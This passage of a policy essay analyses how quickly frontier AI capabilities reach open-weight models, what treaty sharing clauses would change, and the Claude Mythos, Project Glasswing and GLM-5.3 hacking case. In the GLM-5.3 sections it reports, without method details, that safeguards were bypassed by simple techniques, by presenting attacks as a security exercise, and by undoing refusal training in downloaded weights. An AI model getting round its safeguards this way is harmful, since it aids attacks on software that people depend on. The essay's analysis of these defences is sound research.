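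These differences directly affect the estimate of added risk. With the twelve recipients and the 0.5% monthly chance of an incident used earlier, a lag of two months gives 0.12 expected incidents and a lag of eight months gives 0.48. If defences improve at the rate assumed earlier, the figures are 0.10 and 0.27. A company or government that wants a transfer to look safe could largely achieve that by choosing a benchmark that shows a short lag. For a dangerous capability, the figures from private tests and long tasks seem better, since someone planning an attack needs the model to work on a problem that was not in its training data, probably for hours.

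### Models that outsiders cannot use

All these comparisons measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale, but the capability may have existed inside the company for months by then. Raschka makes this point about the Anthropic scores, and Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate may be too low because leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons.

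No one seems to have systematically measured how long companies have models before releasing them, since companies seldom publish scores for unreleased models. In one older case, OpenAI announced o3, with test results, on December 20, 2024, 117 days before the release date Epoch AI lists, April 16, 2025. OpenAI must have had the model for some time before the announcement. Counting from the announcement instead of the release would add almost four months to the lag of any open-weight model that later caught up with o3.

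If a treaty gives members only models that are already on sale, they get no access before release, and the published lags correctly measure their head start over freely available models. If members work inside a joint laboratory or have a right to see unreleased systems, their head start also includes the months before release. With an ordinary lag of eight months and a release delay like o3's, it would be about a year.

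### What "within a year or two" means now

Nearly every capability measured recently has spread to open models in less than a year, counting from public release and assuming the recipient has good servers. Open models take about two to six months to catch up on exam-style science questions and routine programming, and more like six to ten on unfamiliar reasoning problems and large programming jobs. In hacking, the lag was four or five months for short tasks and about seven, sometimes more, for long unsupervised attacks. Epoch AI tested visual reasoning with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and found open-weight models about seven months behind. Any figure for biology remains a guess. A year or more is still realistic for a capability that its developer keeps private for a long time before release.

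These waiting times measure when a model can be downloaded, but the largest open models are very hard to run at home. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2,800 gigabytes, while a top gaming card holds about 32. An H200, one of the data-centre chips on which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, holds 141 gigabytes, so just loading Kimi K3 takes 20 of them. Heavier compression might halve the number of chips, but it usually lowers quality somewhat.

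Someone willing to rent machines faces a much lower barrier. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models they matched. A criminal group with a little money can therefore run a model not much later than it can download it. But renting leaves a customer record, and an attentive host may notice what the machines are doing.

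People who want to avoid that and have only their own computer must wait for smaller models to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. If that still holds, a lone attacker working in secret is perhaps twice as far behind the frontier as a state agency with its own servers, so a shared model would save the attacker correspondingly more time, provided they could use it unobserved.

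A government with few chips may wait longest to put a freely available model to wide use. A single attack needs a rented server for a few hours, but a health ministry that wants a model of K3's size in every clinic needs racks of chips running all day. The ministry could have the weights within months of frontier models reaching that level and still be unable to offer the model to patients years later.

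## What makes capability spread, and would an agreement slow it?

Capability spreads within a few months because engineers work out how a rival trained its model, companies publish weights, developers train on another model's answers, and smugglers move chips across borders. A treaty could stop some of these activities but would barely affect the rest, so the effect of its sharing clause depends on which of them continue.

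### Falling costs

In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could label a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy. Four years later it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace such falls to two causes: chips do more calculations per dollar, and better methods need fewer calculations. In their notation, a developer that invests i dollars gets performance

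p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts dollars into calculations and f_a converts calculations into performance. Both functions improve over time, so the same money buys a better model each year.

This progress lowers the price of reaching a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also raises the performance that a given budget buys, which they call the performance effect. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to progress in learning from less data. The biggest spenders benefit from the performance effect too, so they stay ahead. In one illustration, a large investor is the first to train a model with a particular capability. A mid-sized company does so later and an individual later still, but by then the large investor has a much better model.

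Pilz and colleagues infer that large investors will usually also be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities, which leaves some time to prepare before others can train similar models. They allow for exceptions. Specialised biological models may need little computing power. AlphaFold used about a thousandth as much as GPT-3, a language model OpenAI trained in the same year. A company may also fail to notice what its own model can do until users find out. Where performance has a limit, as in reading handwritten digits, the leaders eventually can't improve further and everybody else catches up.

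### Why the lag is not two years

Suppose a developer has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and training efficiency triples every year. The developer can match today's leading model once efficiency has risen tenfold, which takes

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years, or 25 months.

Actual lags are much shorter. Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months for open-weight models in 2026 and seven months for Chinese models since 2023.

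Part of the explanation is that threefold is probably too low. That figure comes from a study of models up to 2023, which covered only the first and longest stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. For models from 2023 to 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured the yearly fall in the minimum computing power needed to reach a given test score. The median across score levels was 16-fold, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Results for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, so the data are thin. One critic objected in the comments on the post that developers of later models are more likely to have trained them for the tests. Both sides still ended up expecting a fall of roughly 13- to 20-fold over the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates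 tenfold, with an 80% range from two- to fiftyfold.

The example also assumes that the follower's computing power stays fixed. The computing power behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that the gap in computing power between the richest developers and their poorer rivals has stayed roughly constant. If so, the rivals' computing power has grown at a similar pace. If efficiency rises by a factor g each year and the follower's computing power by a factor b, the lag in years is ln 10 / ln(g × b).

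| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag if the follower's computing power is fixed | Lag if it grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

The estimates behind the lower rows count every way of matching an old score more cheaply, so they include some copying from the leaders. A developer with nobody to copy might well improve more slowly.

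Some followers also have far more than a tenth of the leader's resources. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models on a common scale on which the frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year. The top ten models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within 0.2 units of one another, or about four months of progress.

Very small developers may have to wait longer than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the most important improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. Ten years of better algorithms may have made tiny runs only 20 times more efficient, a smaller gain than better chips provided. An earlier estimate for the whole field was 22,000 times. The paper's experiments were small and left out gains from better training data, so the exact ratio is doubtful. But if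 the pattern holds, the access effect is weakest for the lone actors people worry about most, at least when they train their own models.

Most people never train a model, so the price of using one matters more to them. Roodman and Bye (2026) find in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The price falls 75-fold a year just after a capability appears and about fivefold a year two years later. Someone who cannot afford a new capability may therefore be able to afford it within months, although someone who pays to use a closed model gets only its answers.

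### Know-how

A developer can learn a method from a published paper, but still needs the chips, data and practical experience to use it. Leading companies also now publish much less about their methods. As Pilz and colleagues point out, OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023.

Methods still get out when employees change jobs, researchers gossip, or a rival works them out from public information. Knowing that something can be done also helps, because a rival can then concentrate on repeating it. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers had reasoning models within months. Cloutier and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which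 one laboratory jumps ahead and the others reverse-engineer the advance.

Copying a method still takes time and computing power. Even a rival that understood a new method on the day of release would need a new training run, which might take three months, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they would hardly do if they could learn what they needed from their competitors. The leaders copy too, especially from developers who publish their models, so copying gets rivals each capability sooner but does not necessarily close the gap.

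### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights gives others permanent access to the finished model, but not the chips to run it at scale or the skill to train the next one.

This route depends on decisions by a handful of companies, which sometimes change course. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for open models in an essay. By April 2026 Meta seemed to be moving towards closed ones, although it said it would eventually offer open versions. Alibaba showed signs of a similar shift, while Baidu moved towards open models after the success of DeepSeek-R1. If the few companies behind the best open models stopped publishing them, the lag would start to grow immediately, even if training costs kept falling as before.

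Publishers of open models have commercial reasons to keep releasing them. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. A government that wanted to end open release would therefore face objections from its own companies as well as from the publishers.

### Distillation

A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The developer asks the stronger model difficult questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and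 assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model.

Distillation, which trains a smaller model on another model's outputs, seems to transfer narrow skills better than broad knowledge. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models distilled from it. R1 solved 97% of the problems on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and the smallest distilled model still solved 84%. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and the smallest model scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Distillation also does not replace the large-scale trial and error by which models learn to reason in many different settings, and it cannot be used on a model that its owner keeps private.

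Distillation has become a serious diplomatic dispute between the United States and China. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems. American officials had already warned at talks in Chengdu in July that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

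Sources also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

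These positions may be closer than they sound. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and distillation cuts the computing power it needs by a factor of four. Other efficiency gains then have to make up only a factor of 2.5. Since ln 2.5 is about 40% of ln 10, the lag falls by about 60%, whatever the rate of those gains. Distillation would be the largest single cause of the follower catching up, but the follower would still need other progress to cover the remaining 40%. If distillation cut the requirement by a factor of only 1.5, the lag would fall by about 18%, and the American official would be wrong.

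For the strongest recent models, the smaller figure may be closer to the truth. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues from K3's results that distillation contributed relatively little at most, and credits Moonshot with doing the ordinary work on data, algorithms and training well. This is an outsider's informed judgement rather than a measurement. If American companies manage to block distillation, the lag over the following year should provide better evidence than anything available now.

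Dangerous capabilities may be harder to distil than others, because a developer can distil only what it can get the stronger model to produce, and the leading companies try to block dangerous answers. This would fit The Decoder's suggestion that Kimi K3 was relatively weak at hacking because it had learnt partly from Claude. If so, safeguards on closed models slow the spread of dangerous skills to other models, as well as limiting what people can do with the closed models themselves.

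### Theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, possibly one that its developer had decided never to release. Pilz and colleagues expect that competitors, states or major terrorist groups may try this. The thief still needs servers to run the model and gains little of the skill that went into making it. Victims may never discover or disclose a theft, so the published lags cannot account for it. A treaty that gave twelve governments the weights of an unreleased model would create twelve more places where it could be stolen.

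### Chips and rented computers

Computing power limits how large a model a chip buyer can train and how many people can use it, though the buyer also needs data and people who know how to train a model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in Epoch AI's November newsletter that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

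American export controls are partly responsible for China's chip shortage, and in November 2026 Washington announced that it would tighten them. Chinese companies can still get around them. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, as Stewart notes in the October issue, and Chinese companies can also rent computers through the cloud. For comparison, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI thinks the shortage makes China unlikely to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years, though it is less sure about what follows. Of all the routes by which capability spreads, chips look the easiest for a government to restrict, because they are physical goods from a few suppliers, whereas a training method can be described in an email.

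### What a treaty would do to the baseline

All of this describes a world without an agreement. A treaty to limit AI would close some of these routes on purpose.

Miotti's draft would ban the development of any system trained with more than 10^24 calculations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many, and the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26. No company in a member state could legally train a new frontier model, so none could publish the weights of one or sell its answers for others to train on. The draft has no article restricting publication, so researchers could still share better methods.

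The MIRI draft would also close that route, because it would limit sharing research and selling chips to outsiders as well as ban large training runs. Capabilities that open models had before either treaty would stay available to everyone, so sharing them would add almost nothing to proliferation. Later capabilities could take much longer to spread.

If a treaty ended publication and distillation, froze the follower's computing power, and slowed efficiency gains to one doubling a year, a tenfold gap would take ln 10 / ln 2 ≈ 3.3 years to close, or 40 months instead of perhaps four. With the twelve recipients from the earlier example and a constant monthly risk, giving them a new capability early would then add 2.4 expected incidents instead of 0.24. If defences improved at the rate assumed in that example, it would add 0.36 instead of 0.18, and 0.36 is the total number of incidents those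 recipients would ever be expected to cause with that capability.

This matters only if the treaty leaves something advanced to share. Under Miotti's cap, members could lawfully share only smaller models with one another. Under the MAGIC proposal, the joint facility would continue advanced development after everyone else had stopped. Its systems might be years ahead of anything available elsewhere, so if it let member states deploy them, the sharing clause would cause nearly all of the spread.

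A negotiator who promises that a treaty will stop the spread of advanced AI therefore cannot defend the treaty's sharing clause by arguing that advanced AI spreads anyway.

The sharing clause can add risk compared with an identical treaty that lacks it, yet reduce risk compared with no treaty. The figure of 2.4 incidents comes from the first comparison. If enough countries would refuse to sign without the clause, the realistic alternative is no treaty, and the whole world gets the capability within months, not just twelve recipients. The right comparison depends on whether the countries that matter would have joined without the offer of sharing, which is mainly a question of diplomacy.

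### How long could the limits hold?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that anybody could enforce nonproliferation for long. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that training costs are small for a state and keep falling for everyone else. Enforcement would need unprecedented international coordination, and a world that relied on it would be badly prepared if enforcement failed. They instead favour defences that work even when many people have the technology.

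The arithmetic of a compute cap partly supports them. Miotti anticipates that a given capability will need less computing power over time and provides for a review at least once a year. If efficiency triples annually, the parties must cut the cap by two thirds every year to keep the same capabilities out of reach. A cap of 10^24 calculations would fall to 10^21 in a little over six years, or in three years if efficiency rises tenfold annually. A data-centre chip that does 400 trillion useful calculations a second needs about a month to do 10^21. Inspectors could probably find the thousand chips needed to do 10^24 in the same time, but they could not find every individual chip running for a month.

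Efficiency might not keep rising at that pace under a treaty. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured progress came from a few methods that pay off more at larger scale, and from better data, some of it distilled from stronger models. A treaty that capped training and kept the strongest models private would remove part of both sources of progress. The evidence for the effect of scale is extrapolated from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than the training runs in question, so it is too uncertain to rely on. But it is a reason to think a cap could last longer than the recent trend implies.

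Pilz and colleagues favour some controls, but they also expect a pause in development to work only while few actors have the relevant capability, and they concede that full control may never be possible. This seems right, and it limits what a treaty can achieve, but it does not fully vindicate the short-lag view. If the limits held for five years and then collapsed, recipients of a model shared in the first year could still have had a four-year head start.

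How much an agreement slowed the spread of AI capability would depend largely on which countries stayed outside it. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, but the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. If China stayed out and its companies kept publishing their models, everyone could still download them, including people in member countries. The treaty's limits would then do little to delay access to anything those companies could build.

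But they might build it more slowly if the American leaders had stopped. Copying and distillation help a developer catch up only with what someone else has already built. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers also warned that their own method could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. A treaty that only the United States joined might therefore still delay capabilities that no one has reached yet. A treaty that neither country joined would not cover the frontier or most of the best open-weight models, and its members could share whatever they liked below that level without making much difference.

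## What did a few months' delay achieve in the case of Claude Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to slow the spread of a dangerous capability without any treaty. Its model Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. The company gave access to organisations that maintain important software instead of putting the model on sale, hoping they would repair their code before attackers had anything similar. Less than five months later, anyone could download an open-weight model with roughly comparable skills.

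### A head start for defenders

Anthropic announced the arrangement, called Project Glasswing, on April 7. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access to the model to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so their head start was a little longer than it appears from the public dates.

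The partners used Mythos Preview only through Anthropic's service or a cloud company's. The case therefore provides some evidence about supervised access to a closed model, but much less about what happens when a government receives a copy it can keep.

Some foreign organisations got access too. Britain's AISI tested the model in the spring. On June 2, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, places them in more than 15 countries. Anthropic also planned to work with the US and allied governments on bringing in more partners. But no treaty gave any country a right to the model, so a foreign government that wanted access had to persuade Anthropic. Within two weeks it was clear that such a government also needed Washington's consent.

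### Eighteen days in June

By June Anthropic had two newer models, Mythos 5 and a version of it for the general public, Fable 5. On June 12, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon alerted senior White House officials to a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Fable 5. The White House responded with export controls that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule too complicated to comply with, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

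The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to hunt for security risks and deal with them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about any malicious use it found, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Security leaders had pressed for the export controls to be lifted because limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. They seem at least partly right. Anyone who relied on the two new models lost eighteen days, about an eighth of the time defenders had between April 7 and the release of a comparable open-weight model. But attackers lost something too, since Fable 5 was available to the public and someone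 had found a way around its safeguards, and it is hard to know which side lost more.

The Stimson Center also warns that governments can use such restrictions as political leverage over companies. Governments could gain the same leverage over other countries. A foreign ministry that had built its cyber defences around Fable 5 would have lost the model almost overnight because of a decision in Washington. After that, prospective members might find a treaty that promised only access to closed models less attractive, and might ask for the model weights instead.

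Other commentators thought the dispute was pointless. In the last week of June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer believed anyone could restrict these capabilities to well-meaning users. Uren's argument, which applies the short-lag view to hacking, came two months before the open-weight model in question existed.

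In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could already have used something equally good, and Glasswing delayed nothing. Evidence from outside Anthropic at least partly contradicts him. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Mozilla fixed more than ten times as many flaws in a version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview as it had with Anthropic's previous model. But Anthropic accepts that publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws. Mythos Preview's advantage was probably larger in exploiting flaws, which is what attackers care about, than in finding them.

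### How close was GLM-5.3?

On August 14 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because it considered the model so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That puts the weights' release at about August 28, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Z.ai got there quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company only fine-tuned GLM-5.2, meaning it gave the finished model further training, instead of training a new one from scratch. The British and American measurements of GLM-5.2 date from July, so a treaty body relying on them would have had an outdated baseline by the end of August.

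Z.ai presented the release as an argument against restricted access. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that, in Z.ai's view, advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few companies with closed models. Z.ai had also added safeguards, including screening risky requests and training the model to reject malicious tasks.

These safeguards did not hold up well. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their comparison needs some caution. But Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, also triggered no safeguards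 at any provider when they used GLM-5.3 to attack a browser for research, having described the work as a security exercise. AISI also points out that people who have a model's weights can often undo its training to refuse.

There is less agreement on whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and generally defends open models, thinks it did. Fasano and colleagues, whose company warns about open models, also treat it as similarly capable. Epoch AI's figures are less clear. Barry found a lag of six to seven months, which gives late January or February, before Mythos Preview, if counted back from the August release, and March or April if counted back from October.

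The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that require many dependent steps. The model completed three of them at least once each, the firm's best result for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular also gave the model open-source programs in which the testers had planted flaws. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model's memory of the original code had helped it. Closed models also benefit from such memory, so these tests may overstate how well any of the models would do on unfamiliar software.

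GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have matched Mythos Preview at building individual attacks, though perhaps not at carrying out long ones. The delay was about 143 days for a criminal who needs one working attack on one common program, but longer if the standard is full parity.

### What did defenders fix in the meantime?

The best public figures come from the May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the partners' software. Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Only a small share of the serious flaws in those projects had been fixed.

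| Open-source flaws of high or critical severity, May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model itself rated this severe | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that really were this severe | 1,094 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers, some without a full check | 530 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 75 |

The Cloud Security Alliance counts flaws of every severity and finds an even lower patch rate, with 97 patched of the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported. Schneier found it odd that so few flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic had a reason to withhold them, since details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but outsiders still had to take much of its account on trust.

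Anthropic thinks its count of patches is too low, because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. It also attributes the low count to maintainers being overwhelmed. They were already receiving many worthless bug reports written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

If the rates in the table held, the scan had already found almost 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. To fix them all by August 28, maintainers would have needed to patch about 39 a day from May 22. Between April 7 and May 22, they had patched fewer than two a day. The pace surely increased over the summer as deadlines approached, but it would have needed to rise more than twentyfold.

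Companies that could repair their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable but publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So the delay helped users of large commercial products most, and did much less for people who depend on software that a few volunteers maintain. Many people are in both groups, because commercial products contain a lot of open-source code.

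### Black October

Less than two months after GLM-5.3's release, so many critical flaws became public that people called the month Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) names PHP2Shell, which affected the programming language PHP, and the disclosures about GitLab, a service where developers store code. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that teams that respond to attacks were under strain, and takes the strain as a sign that the system was working.

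The wave of disclosures is weak evidence about the effect of open models like GLM-5.3, because defenders with closed models had been finding thousands of serious flaws since the spring. Some of October's turmoil probably came from defenders finding more flaws than the industry could comfortably handle, which could have happened even if Z.ai had kept the model's weights private.

Epoch AI's test on Firefox is better evidence. In it, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into attacks before users had received the fixes. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research in total, though each successful attack cost only about $1,000. They gave the model up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after roughly the same total spending, but Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

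The result is a little discouraging, because Firefox was one of Glasswing's success stories. Its developers had made hundreds of repairs with the help of Mythos Preview, but an open-weight model could still compromise all six versions they released between September 17 and October 26. Attackers can use each published repair to find the flaw in versions people are still using. Before August, few attackers had the skill or the access to a frontier model to do this, but since then anyone with a modest budget has been able to try.

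Mozilla benefited from the test because the attacks on the latest versions also depended on an unpublished flaw, which Ament and colleagues reported and Mozilla fixed on October 27. Both browsers now ship updates every week, but an attack took only two days. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep repairs private until they are ready to ship. They don't say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

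### Would an open release in April have been worse?

Lambert has made the best-known case that the delay mattered less than people feared. In the spring, he conceded in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open model of this kind was a harder case than earlier scares, because the danger to computer systems was real and present, while the danger from GPT-4 had been more hypothetical. A few weeks before the end of October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, he saw little evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, there would clearly have been more attacks, but the release would have accelerated what was coming anyway rather than caused a step change in risk.

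He was responding to strong warnings. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model, and Anthropic had written that the consequences of such capabilities spreading could be severe.

By October 30, Lambert had grown more nervous about his argument, though he largely stood by it, and he admitted that he was not an expert on cybersecurity. He expected the whole industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He still thought people were good at muddling through. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, since someone using the Firefox flaw would still have to get people to visit a particular website.

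The weakness in his argument is that it draws conclusions about the spring from what happened in the autumn. An attacker with GLM-5.3 in September faced software that defenders had spent five months repairing, while an attacker with the same capability in April would have faced it before those repairs. The calm after August could mean that the capability was never very dangerous, or that Glasswing worked. Nobody can test this directly, because Anthropic did not publish the weights in April.

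Attackers' apparent failure to do much damage in September supports Lambert if defenders had fixed only a small part of what Mythos Preview found, because attackers then still had plenty of targets. If defenders had fixed most of it, we can learn very little about April from the calm in September. Judging by the repair figures for May, which are limited evidence, his argument looks fairly good for open-source software but rather weak for browsers and large commercial products, where companies repaired a lot.

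Two months is also a short time to judge by. Criminals need time to learn a new tool, and intruders stealing secrets try not to be noticed. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Lambert considers one of the more reasonable voices, had predicted chaos in April. Lambert thinks the chaos so far has been confined to those running large digital products, but accepts that this could change.

Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, interpret the same autumn very differently. They compare it to the first weeks of 2020, when few people understood what the coronavirus was about to do, and list recent incidents that include a $6.34 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at the US Air Force and the password manager 1Password. The list is alarming but shows little about GLM-5.3. Some entries are not attacks, such as a halt to American flights after a router upgrade.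 Lambert considers the Binance theft a poor indicator of new harm because hackers have robbed cryptocurrency companies for years.

Lambert seems closer to the truth about the size of the harm so far, though he would probably agree that the evidence is thin. But even if he is right, sharing could still do harm. A sharing clause gives others the capability sooner, and whether that matters depends on what defenders would have done with the lost months.

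### How long do defences need?

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of circulation permanently is hopeless because they become cheaper so quickly. She proposed using the adaptation window, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for their arrival. AISI similarly describes the lag of open-weight models in hacking as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models.

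*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of measures people can take in that time: those that avoid a harmful use, those that stop such a use from causing harm, and those that limit the damage afterwards. In hacking, these would include checking who may use a powerful model, repairing software, and keeping backups from which a hospital can restore its records. Glasswing concentrated on repairs, but an organisation that cannot repair software itself can still make backups, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep logs that reveal an intruder.

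Five months is more than enough time to deal with a single flaw. A patch takes about two weeks, and by convention researchers then wait around 45 days before publishing the details so that users can install it, which makes about two months in total. But the convention also gives developers up to 90 days to produce a patch, so a maintainer who received a report after May 30 could still have been within the deadline when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

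When thousands of flaws are found at once, the number of people who can check and repair them matters more than the number of days. If maintainers can handle 50 a month, an extra month of delay gets 50 more repairs. Paying for twice as many maintainers would get as many repairs done in five months as the original group could do in ten. The earlier calculation, in which the monthly risk falls as defences improve, used a fixed speed of improvement, but money and organisation can change that speed. Anthropic's $100 million in free usage greatly increased the number of reported flaws, while its $4 million in donations did much less to increase the number of people who could repair them.

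Defenders also keep working after an open model catches up. From October 6 Anthropic offered three levels of access to its best models, including the newer Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who pass its checks. As long as the best closed models stay ahead of open ones, those defenders can keep looking for flaws with better tools than most attackers have. But each new model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, so the repairs may never be complete. Anthropic warned in April that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months.

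A few months' delay would help much less in biology, because nobody can vaccinate a population against a pathogen that does not exist yet, whereas a developer can repair a program before anyone attacks it. Scientists published the coronavirus genome in January 2020, but no regulator authorised a thoroughly tested vaccine until almost eleven months later, and many poor countries waited another year or more for most of their doses. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to reduce the time to a first vaccine to 100 days, but that period would still start only after an outbreak had begun.

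Governments can take more general measures beforehand. They can stockpile protective equipment, monitor sewage for new diseases, improve the air in public buildings and require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Most of these measures take years because they need laws, budgets and construction. If the lag in biology is similar to the five months in the Mythos case, it will be far too short to put them in place.

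A few months' delay therefore helps more in software than in biology. In software, defenders can use the time to remove a real part of the danger if they have access to the tool and enough people to make the repairs. In biology, the delay would still spare the world a few months of risk, but defences would barely improve in that time. Protecting people from biological misuse by treaty would require holding the capability back for years, or starting to build defences well before any model had it.

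## Can a lead of a few months decide a contest between states?

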